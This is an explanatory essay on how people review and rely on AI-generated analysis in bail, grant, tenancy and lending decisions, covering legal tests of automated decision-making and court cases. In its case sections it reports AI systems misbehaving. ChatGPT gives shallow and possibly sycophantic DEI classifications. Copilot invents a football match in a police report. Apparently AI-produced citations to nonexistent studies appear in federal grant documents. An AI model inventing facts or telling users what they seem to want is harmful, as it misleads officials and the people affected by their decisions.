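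On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done at least as well by overriding it at random. The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, seemingly by making good use of information it lacked. In a survey, they gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances. The less successful judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, and tended to become harsher after an unrelated defendant committed a serious crime.

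One objection is that a decision-maker is responsible for more than one measured outcome. This matters less for bail, because the law in that city required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar when the researchers changed how they measured it. But the comparison kept each judge's release rate fixed, so it can't show how many people a court should jail to prevent one missed hearing. A more accurate risk score doesn't settle that question, which is a judgement about liberty and safety.

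The objection is stronger for the charity. Suppose its AI predicts how many people each project will help. A panel that funds a small project in a neglected region will seem mistaken by that measure, even if the charity exists partly to serve such places. The panel may also owe rejected applicants an explanation they can understand and challenge. But reviewers shouldn't use "wider considerations" to defend any override they like. If neglected regions deserve extra weight, the charity can write that rule down and apply it to all 200 applications.

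Fewer overrides don't always mean better decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright's results fit the idea that judges risk less blame for a lenient decision when it was recommended, because they can point to the recommendation if a released defendant commits a crime.

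An organisation can also change how much effort each choice takes. If approving a recommendation takes one click and refusing it takes a page of reasons, tired staff will approve. The charity could ask for one sentence of explanation for either choice, and ask anyone who overrides the AI what information they have that it lacked. That would allow overrides based on private information, which the best judges used well, and discourage those based on a general feeling.

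Reminding people of their responsibility when they disagree with the AI may also help. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu had 96 doctors in China diagnose ten written cases and then see GPT-5.2's advice. Doctors given these reminders were right 71.7% of the time, compared with 59.2% for those told nothing about responsibility. Doctors told that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers were right 49.6% of the time. That drop could be due to chance, but their confidence was a significantly worse guide to their accuracy. Each group had only 24 doctors, so other researchers should repeat the experiment before hospitals rely on it.

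### Three arrangements for a grant panel

The charity could use its AI in three ways. The times below are assumptions, based on each application having one reviewer, who takes 45 minutes to read it and draft an assessment.

| Arrangement | Reviewers' time for 200 applications | Errors it tends to let through | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first: the reviewer reads the AI's assessment, spot-checks it and signs | 20 minutes each, 67 hours | Whatever the AI misses or misjudges, possibly in the same way every time | Approvals within seconds; overrides near zero |
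| Human first: the reviewer scores the application, then sees the AI's separate score | 50 minutes each, 167 hours | The reviewer's own mistakes, if she dismisses good advice | Scores that never change; first scores that closely match the hidden AI scores |
| AI as critic: the reviewer writes a draft, and the AI lists objections but gives no score | 55 minutes each, 183 hours | Points that both miss; mistakes in the draft that the AI goes along with | The same stock reply to every objection, or every objection accepted |

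Showing reviewers the AI's analysis first saves 100 hours or more, but only because they read less. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors worked through each case themselves whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after giving their own. Those who saw it first took 631 seconds per case, compared with 688 for those who saw it second. If the charity required its reviewers to read every application in full, most of the saving would disappear.

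Whether reading less is safe depends on what the AI is good at. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models noticed weaknesses introduced into six proposals to a UK research funder. The models' comments were mostly valid but focused more on compliance with the rules than on the overall merit of the research, and the results varied a lot. A reviewer who starts from such an assessment may spend her 20 minutes on the lack of a data plan and never consider whether the idea is good.

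There is some field evidence on AI as a critic. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) describes an experiment at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in which an AI offered optional feedback on 20,000 paper reviews. About 27% of reviewers revised their reviews, which became longer and more informative. Using AI to help write the review itself is riskier. The same paper cites an analysis in which AI-assisted reviews scored submissions slightly higher than human reviews of the same submissions did, and increased their chance of acceptance.

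Nobody can read a ten-page application in 30 seconds, so an approval that fast shows that the reviewer relied on the AI. A lack of overrides is harder to interpret, because it depends on how many errors the AI made. If the AI misjudges 20 of the 200 applications and reviewers independently catch half of such errors, the chance that they override none is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. If it misjudges only two, the chance is one in four. To test whether reviewers are checking, the charity could add a few old applications with known faults, along with AI assessments that miss them, and see whether reviewers approve them all.

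The charity can use different arrangements for different applications. According to *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, the Spanish foundation la Caixa sends the proposals that its language models score lowest to two experts for quick reviews. It rejects a proposal at that stage only if both experts also judge it weak. All other proposals go on to three detailed reviews, so a high AI score is not enough to win a grant.

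Suppose the charity did this with its lowest-scoring 60 applications. Two ten-minute reviews of each would take 20 hours. If it then rejected 40 of them, it would avoid three 45-minute reviews for each, or 90 hours of work, for a net saving of 70 hours. If the AI and each expert independently had a 20% chance of misjudging a good application, all three would misjudge it 0.8% of the time. But the experts may guess that the AI gave these applications low scores. If this raised each expert's chance of error to 50%, all three would be wrong 5% of the time. Mixing in some higher-scoring applications, without saying which they are, would help keep the experts' judgements independent.

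The charity could also divide the work by question. The AI could check budgets, deadlines and eligibility for all 200 applications and give a page reference for each problem so reviewers could verify it quickly. Reviewers would then score the merit of each project before seeing any AI opinion. The AI's objections are most likely to change a decision near the cut-off, so the charity could request them only for the applications ranked 21st to 80th. If each application took ten minutes, reviewers would spend 10 hours answering objections instead of 33.

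## Deciding who is responsible and when advice counts as a decision in law

A charity whose reviewers approve AI assessments in 30 seconds has a quality problem, and a bank or landlord that does the same may also have a legal one. Several laws give people extra rights when software makes an important decision about them, such as the right to an explanation or to have a person reconsider the case. An organisation could try to avoid these duties by keeping the software and paying someone to sign its results.

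Lawmakers and courts have asked how much the software's output influenced the result, and they have drawn the line in different places. The law would be easy to evade if any human signature were enough to show that a person made the decision. But if it covered every use of software, it would apply to a letting agent who adds up an applicant's income in a spreadsheet.

### How different laws measure influence

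Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. European data protection authorities have long held that the article still applies if a member of staff gives the decision only a token review, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result.

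On 7 December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a loan applicant, and a lender then refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

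The Court was concerned that applicants would otherwise have nobody to ask for an explanation. The lender usually didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA did know, but it argued that it had made no decision, which would have left it with nothing to explain. The ruling gives the supplier of an analysis legal duties even though someone else acts on it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, mainly to make the contract exception easier to use, but kept the word "solely", so the same argument about signatures would continue.

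The EU's AI Act classifies a system before anyone uses it on a particular case. An annex lists sensitive uses, including hiring and assessing creditworthiness, that normally bring strict "high-risk" duties. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is exempt from those duties if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance by not "materially influencing" decisions. A tool that only sorts incoming documents might be exempt. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people by evaluating things such as their finances or behaviour. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for these uses.

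The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 keeps the word "solely" and defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether there was such involvement must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. These provisions took effect in February 2026 and let organisations automate more decisions than before, provided that people can get information, contest the result and ask for human intervention.

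California's privacy regulations are more specific about what a human reviewer has to do. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A decision falls outside them only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses that already use such technology for important decisions, including those about housing, have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

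Colorado's 2024 AI law covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in an important decision. The state postponed it, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The new law applies from 1 January 2027 and covers technology that materially influences such a decision. Technology does this if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

New York City's Local Law 144, which applies only to hiring and promotion, requires employers to commission bias audits of tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city has enforced this requirement since July 2023. Under its rules, a tool's score meets this test if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the score 34% of the weight, and interviews and experience 33% each, has to commission an audit.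 If it cuts the score's weight to 32% and raises the others to 34% each, it may not have to, although it would probably hire almost the same people.

Employers are also the first to judge whether their tools meet the test. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of 391 employers, found only 18 published audits. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer that publishes nothing may have concluded that the law doesn't cover its tool.

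### A tenant score followed in 95 of 100 cases

Suppose a large landlord buys a score for each person who applies for a flat. The score predicts whether the applicant will pay the rent, and the landlord's policy is to accept people who score above 600. A letting officer makes the final decision and follows the score in 95 of 100 cases.

Either a hurried officer or a thorough one could produce that figure. The hurried officer looks at the score and signs, departing from it five times because applicants ring to complain. The thorough officer reads the bank statements and references and forms a view before looking at the score, then follows her own judgement in the five cases where she disagrees with it. The table assumes that the landlord operates where each law applies and meets that law's other conditions.

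| Law | Hurried officer | Thorough officer |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, the landlord's decision | Probably automated, because her review is a token gesture | Not solely automated |
| GDPR after SCHUFA, the supplier's score | A decision, if low scores almost always lead to refusal | Probably not a decision |
| EU AI Act | High-risk if the score assesses creditworthiness, because it also profiles people | The same |
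| United Kingdom | Probably no meaningful human involvement | Meaningful involvement |
| California | Covered, because she analyses nothing besides the score | Not covered, if she understands the score and can overrule it |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Covered | Covered if the score affects any outcome |
| New York City, for a similar hiring score | Covered, because the score outweighs everything else | Probably not covered |

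The 95% figure is enough to settle very few of these questions. It is irrelevant under the AI Act, which classifies the system regardless of how the officer uses it. Under the other laws, someone has to find out what she read, what she was allowed to change and whether the score affected her view.

The figure also may not show how often people with low scores are refused, which was the important fact in the SCHUFA case. Suppose 20 of the 100 applicants score below 600. If the officer's five departures all favoured these applicants, she refused 15 of the 20, or 75%. If all five were instead refusals of people with high scores, she refused all 20 low scorers. She followed the score equally often in both cases, but a court might well find that she drew strongly on it in the second and hesitate to find so in the first.

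A landlord that wants to know whether its decisions are automated in law should therefore count refusals separately for low and high scores. It should also keep evidence of the officer's review, such as which documents she opened and whether she recorded a view before seeing the score. If she usually has only a minute for each application, the landlord would be safer treating the decisions as automated and giving applicants the corresponding rights.

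Whether some of these laws apply depends on the person's contribution to the decision, while for others it depends on the output's contribution, so a decision can still be covered after a careful review. An officer could spend half an hour on an application, find the evidence evenly balanced and follow the score. Her involvement would be meaningful under UK law, but under Colorado law the score would still have materially influenced the outcome.

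### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

Courts have had few chances to examine in detail how a chatbot's output became an official decision. US District Judge Colleen McMahon was able to do so in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* because she had emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. In April 2025, the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship, cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million in total. McMahon issued her opinion on the cancellations on 7 May 2026.

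President Trump had ordered agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), among other subjects. NEH staff rated the connection of existing grants to these subjects as high, medium, low or none. In March 2025, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh took over the review. They came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the president's executive office. Both were in their twenties and had no experience of government, grant administration or judging humanities projects.

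Fox used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those that NEH staff had rated as unconnected with DEI. He pasted in each project's short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told ChatGPT to respond factually in fewer than 120 characters, starting with "Yes" or "No" and adding an explanation. He didn't define DEI, and he testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

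A limit of 120 characters allows about 20 words, enough to state one reason but not to weigh it against another. The wording "relate at all" also set a very low bar. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a whaling museum that wanted to create an "inclusive" exhibit, for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and for recordings of Boston Pops concerts. One explanation, for a history of the plastics industry's influence on city building codes, ran to almost 180 characters and ended with "#DEI" but gave no reason related to DEI.

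ChatGPT sometimes answered "No", as it did for a programme in which veterans and other people in West Texas would discuss war literature, on the grounds that the project focused on veterans. But it answered "Yes" for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans. McMahon used this pair to show that ethnicity, not merit or waste, separated the grant that DOGE cancelled from the one it had not flagged as DEI.

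Fox copied the answers into the lists of grants to cancel. He testified that the answers were an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could identify any grant that he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation. In all, DOGE cancelled 1,057 grants because it had identified them as related to DEI. Reading the applications for half an hour each would have taken two people six to seven weeks. Fox and Cavanaugh sent most of the cancellations three weeks after their first meeting with NEH's leaders.

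Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, received the lists without being told that ChatGPT had written many of the explanations. He noticed that some made no sense, and on 1 April he emailed Fox to ask him to spare grants whose explanation showed no connection with DEI, while acknowledging that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE then wrote the cancellation letters, typed McDonald's signature on them and sent them from an address outside NEH's official email system.

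The government's original record of the decision contained 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI, keyword searches or DOGE's part in the selection. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, the government allegedly refused to search DOGE's records. After the court ordered it to complete the record, it produced about 3,700 more documents. Anyone using only the original record would have traced the decision no further than McDonald, whose name was on the letters.

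### What the court decided

McMahon found the cancellations unlawful on three separate grounds, and ChatGPT's part in the reasoning was different for each.

The part of the ruling on authority had little to do with AI and would apply equally if Fox had sorted the grants by hand. Congress gave the power to award NEH grants to the agency's chairperson, who must first hear the advice of a council of private citizens. It gave DOGE no power over the grants. The president's orders gave DOGE only an advisory role, and in another case the government had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory". But McMahon looked at who had controlled the lists, overruled objections and sent the letters. She concluded that DOGE had made the decisions and that McDonald's signature was a "fig leaf".

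In Aghion and Tirole's terms, McDonald had formal authority and DOGE had real authority. DOGE had gained control by ignoring his objections and sending the letters itself, rather than by being better informed. McDonald knew far more about the humanities than Fox and Cavanaugh did. The manager who signs refund recommendations unread still has more power than McDonald had, because the company won't pay if she refuses to sign.

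On free speech, McMahon held that the grants supported the recipients' own expression, not a government message, so the government could not withdraw them out of dislike for the views it associated with them. Many projects had nothing to do with DEI, but this made no difference because DOGE had cancelled them believing they did. She also held that the government had unlawfully penalised grants for their association with the Biden administration, a finding that doesn't depend on ChatGPT's answers.

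The government argued that Fox had used ChatGPT only to highlight the context in which a grant might relate to DEI. McMahon understood this as blaming ChatGPT for any discrimination, and she rejected it, writing, "There is no distinction to be drawn here between the Government and ChatGPT." DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers.

The equal protection ruling concerned the use of race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to select grants. Fox had searched the descriptions for words such as "Tribal", "Immigrant" and "Gay". ChatGPT added hundreds of explanations that rested only on a protected characteristic. It classified a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people in the years after the American Civil War, as DEI because the event had affected Black civil rights. Fox agreed in testimony, saying the film was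 "focused on a singular race". McMahon held that AI classifications the government adopts in its official actions are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

Her rejection of the ChatGPT defence is therefore part of the reasoning on free speech and equal protection. Some of her other comments on AI are not needed for any of the rulings, such as her suggestion that ChatGPT might have inferred that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants and invented them to please him. Experiments on sycophancy make this plausible, but nobody tested it. Fox could have done so by asking the same question about the same projects without suggesting that a connection was likely. Her conclusion would be the same either way, because DOGE adopted the answers.

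The opinion also doesn't establish a general duty to review what an AI produces. McMahon treated the lack of review as evidence that DOGE had adopted ChatGPT's reasons as its own. The plaintiffs had argued that the cancellations were "arbitrary and capricious", the standard US courts use to strike down poorly reasoned agency decisions, but McMahon left that claim undecided. If an agency with proper authority used a chatbot carelessly for a lawful purpose, such as finding grants that had missed a reporting deadline, this ruling wouldn't settle whether the agency had broken the law.

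In *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, Ascher (2026) says the key insight of the case is that language models are tools. He recommends that agencies use them only where accountable officials can meaningfully review and validate the work. This advice is sensible and would have ruled out Fox's method, but it goes further than the court did. Ascher also points out that the exchanges with ChatGPT made the government's motives unusually clear. An official who sorted the same grants in her head would have left no list of reasons such as "The book explores a Black-led project". A saved prompt can therefore expose the grounds for a decision, which is relevant to organisations that worry about AI hiding them.

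A Canadian tribunal considered a similar defence in 2024, after the chatbot on Air Canada's website gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger.

McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation letters and barred it from cancelling the same grants again on similar grounds. She did not order it to pay the money immediately, because a claim for payment might belong in a different court. The federal appeals court in New York is considering whether the cancellations violated equal protection, according to *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, an undated summary by the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal think tank. The scholarly societies that sued have also appealed, but according to ACLS's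 *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026), their appeal concerns closed NEH offices and programmes, so it won't settle the questions about ChatGPT.

### Missing studies in the teenage pregnancy grants

A court can also hold likely AI mistakes against an agency without establishing that anyone used AI. In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services changed the rules for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. Programmes had to focus on abstinence, emphasise contraception less and teach "body literacy", which includes fertility. The department cancelled 53 of 66 active grants, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news outlet. Two county governments and several health and education groups sued.

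In August, Judge Christopher Cooper blocked the new rules while the case continues, finding them "likely arbitrary and capricious". HealthDay (2026) reported that the department's grant documents cited seven articles, of which two appeared to be invented and three others were missing from the journals named. Cooper wrote that the documents cited studies that seemed not to exist or not to support the claims, and he called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations".

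The use of AI is an inference from the pattern of errors. No prompt, chat log or testimony about it has become public, and the department didn't answer The Washington Post's questions. But Cooper didn't need to know whether a chatbot or an official had made up the references, because an agency has to give adequate reasons for its policy, and a study that doesn't exist can't provide one.

Cooper had other reasons besides the missing studies. In the passages that Common Dreams quotes, he wrote that Congress had meant to fund a range of approaches, that unrebutted evidence showed abstinence-only programmes to be generally ineffective, and that "body literacy" was a nebulous concept. The department might have lost even if it had cited seven real articles, but a quick check of the references would have denied its opponents an easy argument.

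The ruling is a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a judge can grant before deciding the case. The department could still produce better evidence or persuade the court that its reasons were adequate. Cooper also did not restore the cancelled grants, worth about $67 million, because he wasn't sure he had the power to. The programmes that lost them therefore gained little immediate benefit.

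### Blame without control

The hurried letting officer may have little choice. Suppose her employer gives her 120 applications to decide in an eight-hour day, which leaves four minutes for each. Reading the bank statements and references for one application takes 25 minutes, so, like the manager with 40 refund recommendations, she has to sign most of them without checking the documents. Her name will be on the refusal if a newspaper finds that the landlord turned down a reliable tenant because the supplier had confused him with someone else.

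Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how blame can fall on a person who had only limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but the operators believed it was closed because of a light on the control panel. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. Much of the blame went to operator error, although the operators had reacted to what the panel showed. A letting officer who sees a score of 540, with no sign that it belongs to another man, is in a similar position.

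It is fairer to hold each party responsible for what it could reasonably have prevented. The supplier controls how it matches records to people. The landlord's managers chose the supplier, set the cut-off at 600 and assigned one officer 120 applications a day. The officer chooses which applications to read properly and whether to tell anyone that she can't read the rest. If she had time to open a bank statement that plainly contradicted the score, and didn't, the mistake is largely hers.

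If managers take all the blame, the people below them may check less because they expect no consequences. In the small experiment with Chinese doctors, those reminded of their responsibility made more accurate diagnoses. The reminder could work because the doctors had the cases in front of them and could change their answers, but it wouldn't give the hurried officer another 21 minutes for each application.

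McDonald had little control over which grants DOGE cancelled, but he allowed DOGE to use his name. McMahon called this his "one and only decision". Refusing might not have saved any grants, but it would have made clear to the recipients who was cancelling them. A person may therefore be responsible for pretending to control a decision, even if someone else made it.

The government's ChatGPT argument shifted blame from the people in control to the tool, the reverse of what happens in a moral crumple zone. The same organisation can make both errors. The landlord's managers could tell the refused tenant that "the system" turned him down, then discipline the officer for signing.

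### What a signature should attest

"Reviewed and approved" could describe either officer's work. A signature on a decision that used an AI-generated analysis is more informative if the signer also states:

1. what she decided, and whether she had the time and authority to decide otherwise
2. which AI output she saw, and whether she saw it before forming her own view
3. what other evidence she read
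4. what she didn't check
5. her reason for the decision, in terms specific to the case.

The thorough officer might write, "I refused this application because the rent would take 58% of her income. I read three months of bank statements before I saw the score, which was 540. I didn't contact her previous landlord. I could have accepted her without asking a manager." This note takes about a minute to write. It gives the applicant something definite to dispute and a court most of what it needs to apply the tests in the table.

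The hurried officer, if honest, would write, "I followed the score and read nothing else." An organisation should allow people to write this. Relying on the score alone may be acceptable when the stakes are low and the system is well tested. If the decision is to refuse someone housing, managers would learn from the statement that nobody is reviewing the case.

The managers should sign a separate statement, because the officer can't vouch for matters she doesn't control. They should state why they chose the system, what error rate they found in testing, who set the cut-off and how many cases they give each officer. If the refused tenant complains, these details can help the landlord find where the mistake was made.

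Under legal tests of human involvement, an officer who admits that she only followed the score helps to show that the decision was automated, which brings duties that her employer might prefer to avoid. The employer may therefore give her a standard statement that she considered all the evidence. A landlord that wants truthful statements should have someone outside the lettings department compare a sample of them with the computer's records. If an officer says she read three months of bank statements but the file was open for only 20 seconds, her claim is false, and the auditor should ask her managers how much time they gave her.

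## Measuring whether the analysis changed the decision

A letting officer may truthfully say she read a tenant's score even if it made no difference to her decision. *Counterfactual influence* is the difference between the decision someone made and the one they would have made without the AI-generated analysis. Nobody can observe it directly in a single case, because the officer can't decide the same application both with the score and without ever having seen it.

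A decision can agree with an analysis without being influenced by it. If an applicant earns ten times the rent, the score favours him, but the officer would have accepted him anyway. Suppose she follows the score in 95 of 100 cases, and in 90 of those she would have reached the same answer on her own. The score then changed about five decisions. An analysis can also influence a decision that disagrees with it. If the landlord's policy is to refuse applicants with low scores, an officer may instead ask one for a guarantor, when without the score she would have accepted him outright.

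### The ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans

In October 2025, a safety advisory group in Birmingham, England, advised that visiting supporters should get no tickets for Aston Villa's match against the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November. The group, which advises the city council on safety at sports grounds, was following a recommendation from West Midlands Police. A police report to the group mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham United that never took place. The police later admitted that this reference came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

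The headline of PC Gamer's *UK police apologise to parliament* describes the decision as "based on AI making stuff up", and the headline of Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* puts the error "behind" the ban. The order of events makes both claims doubtful. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) is a letter to the Home Secretary, dated 14 January, from Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales. It reconstructs the events from about 200 documents, 20 interviews and recordings of the meetings. The Home Affairs Committee's February parliamentary report, *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), adds several dates and more evidence about AI.

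| Date in October 2025 | Event | Known AI material |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 October | Police speak to Dutch officers, read Dutch reports and turn against admitting away fans | None |
| 7 October | Police brief the group orally | None |
| 8 October | A commander asks the group to review whether away fans should attend | None |
| 10 October | The commander sends the group's chair a letter with reasons | Some claims about disorder in Amsterdam |
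| 16 October | Police brief the group orally again, and it advises barring away fans | None in the briefing |
| 24 October | Police submit a written report, and the group upholds its advice | The invented match and some claims about Amsterdam |

The group therefore first advised the ban eight days before it received the report containing the invented match. Cooke lists seven other inaccuracies in that report. For example, it put the number of Dutch officers deployed at 5,000, but the Dutch police told his inspectors it was 1,200. It also stated that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river, but according to the Dutch police, one Maccabi supporter ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group.

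The timing doesn't rule out an earlier effect on the police. Cooke wrote that the errors would "of course" have been in the commanders' minds when they decided to recommend the ban. But he inferred this, and he gives no date for the Copilot search that produced the match. If someone ran the search after 16 October, while preparing the written report, no commander could have had the match in mind before then.

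The claims about Amsterdam, where disorder surrounded Maccabi's match against Ajax in November 2024, offer better evidence of possible influence. The committee calls the police's assessment of that disorder the "tipping point" in their decision to seek a ban. It also concludes, partly from confidential evidence, that some of the questionable information in the letter of 10 October came from an AI search, though it doesn't identify which parts. So even if the invented match didn't reach the group's chair, other AI material did, six days before the ban.

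But the police already favoured a ban by then. On 8 October, the national football policing unit told the Home Office that its working assumption was that there would be no away fans. The next day, the group's chair asked the police for a clearer rationale for their preference, and the letter was their reply. The AI's claims may have served mainly to justify a choice already made, or an earlier search could have helped form the preference. The published evidence doesn't show which happened.

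Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits existing expectations, had affected the police's assessment of the fans. Officers with that bias might well have found other reasons for a ban without Copilot. They also had reasons unrelated to AI, including intelligence that some local people were calling for others to arm themselves and the memory of disorder by Legia Warsaw fans in 2023. The committee could not rule out political pressure either.

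If the invented match affected the decision, it most likely did so on 24 October. The group's chair had promised a "wholly fresh consideration", and according to the Home Secretary's statement in Hansard (2026), the record of parliamentary debates, the police's intelligence then "hardened" and the group upheld the ban. The group had reached the same conclusion with less material a week earlier, so it would probably have upheld the ban without the invented match. But ministers had since objected publicly and offered resources to help the upcoming match go ahead with all fans present. A weaker police report might have made it easier for the group to change its mind.

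Even then, the match was a small part of the case. The sentence that Cooke quotes is only about when Maccabi last played in the UK and against whom. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, described the match as one element of an eight- or nine-page document, although he had an obvious interest in playing it down. AI supplied some of the false claims that the police used to argue for the ban, but nobody has shown that the group would have decided differently without them.

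Later inquiries haven't settled this. In an August update, the Independent Office for Police Conduct wrote that the briefing of 24 October "underpinned" the ban (IOPC, 2026). That can be true only of the second decision, since the group had first advised the ban on 16 October. The office is investigating three serving officers, a staff member and Guildford, who has since retired. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The office may still decide that nobody has a case to answer. Proving the allegations wouldn't show that the inaccurate information changed the decision, because an employee can break a duty to check information without affecting the outcome.

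The final inspection report, published in September, recommends quality checks on AI-assisted intelligence and new guidance under which members of safety groups would declare any use of AI, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). A declaration that included the date of each search would have answered the main open question in this case. Asking senior officers did not answer it. Guildford told MPs on 6 January that "We do not use AI", and the committee accepts that nobody had told him otherwise.

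### Hiding the analysis at random

For an organisation that makes many similar decisions, a randomised trial measures influence much better than reconstructing the decisions afterwards. The AI analyses every case, but staff see the analysis in only half of them, chosen at random. Apart from whether staff saw the analysis, the two sets of cases should differ only by chance, so a large difference in the decisions is good evidence of influence.

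Suppose a bank does this with 400 applications for small business loans. Loan officers approve 124 of the 200 applications where they see the AI's analysis (62%) and 100 of the 200 where they don't (50%). The estimated effect is 12 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much that estimate would typically vary by chance, is:

√(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 200 + 0.50 × 0.50 ÷ 200) = 0.049, or 4.9 points

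The 95% confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of 12, or about 2 to 22 points. The bank can be fairly confident that the analysis raised approvals, but it can't tell whether the effect was slight or very large. It would need about 1,600 applications to halve the width of the interval.

Because the AI analysed all 400 applications, the bank can also separate the results by what it recommended.

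| AI's recommendation | Approvals with the analysis shown | Approvals with the analysis hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Approve (140 cases in each group) | 112 (80%) | 84 (60%) |
| Refuse (60 cases in each group) | 12 (20%) | 16 (27%) |
| All 200 cases in each group | 124 (62%) | 100 (50%) |

Officers who saw the analysis made the decision it recommended in 160 of 200 cases (112 approvals and 48 refusals), or 80%. Officers who didn't see it made the recommended decision in 128 of 200 cases, or 64%. Most of the agreement would therefore have happened without the analysis, which added about 16 percentage points. Approvals rose by only 12 points because the AI's recommendations to refuse partly offset its recommendations to approve. But the difference of four approvals in the second row could easily be due to chance.

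None of this shows whether the analysis improved the decisions. Suppose that a year later 8 of the 124 loans in the first group have defaulted, and 5 of the 100 in the second. If a repaid loan earns £2,000 and a default costs £20,000, the first group earned 116 × £2,000 − 8 × £20,000 = £72,000 and the second earned £90,000, so seeing the analysis apparently cost the bank £18,000. If a default costs only £10,000, the first group instead earned £12,000 more than the second. The difference of three defaults could also be luck, so the bank should run the trial for longer before it keeps or drops the tool on these grounds.

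The trial can understate the AI's influence if officers learn from the analyses they see. An officer who reads 50 memos about weak cash flow may start looking for weak cash flow in every application, including those where the memo is hidden. The bank could avoid this by giving the tool to some officers and not others. It would then need more officers and more cases, because officers differ in how strict they are.

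The purpose of the trial is to find out whether the analysis improves decisions. If the bank already knew that it did, staff would have a strong objection that hiding it is unfair to applicants. A court in Dane County, Wisconsin, agreed to a similar experiment with a score that predicts whether defendants will miss court or commit a crime before their trial. Judges saw the score in a random selection of cases. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023), Kosuke Imai and colleagues found in preliminary data that showing judges the score had little overall effect on their decisions.

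### Weaker comparisons

If an organisation can't withhold the analysis, it can ask staff to record a judgement before they see it and another afterwards, as in weight-of-advice experiments. People sometimes change their minds just because they look at a case again. A bank could allow for this by asking officers to reconsider some applications without the AI's analysis. If they change 30 decisions out of 200 after seeing the analysis and 10 out of 200 after reconsidering without it, the AI probably accounts for about 20 of the 30 changes.

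This method measures only the influence that comes after the first judgement. If an AI chose which documents went into the loan file, it has already affected what the officer writes down first. Recording a first judgement may also make her think harder than usual, so the test may underestimate the AI's influence on normal work.

Comparing decisions before and after an organisation adopts the AI is weaker still, because other things change at the same time. Suppose the approval rate rose from 50% to 62% at the bank's branches that introduced the tool, but interest rates fell in the same month. If the approval rate at similar branches without the tool rose from 50% to 58%, only four of the 12 percentage points are plausibly due to the AI. This estimate assumes that approval rates at both sets of branches would have changed by the same amount without the tool. The bank can partly check this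 by seeing whether the rates moved together in earlier years.

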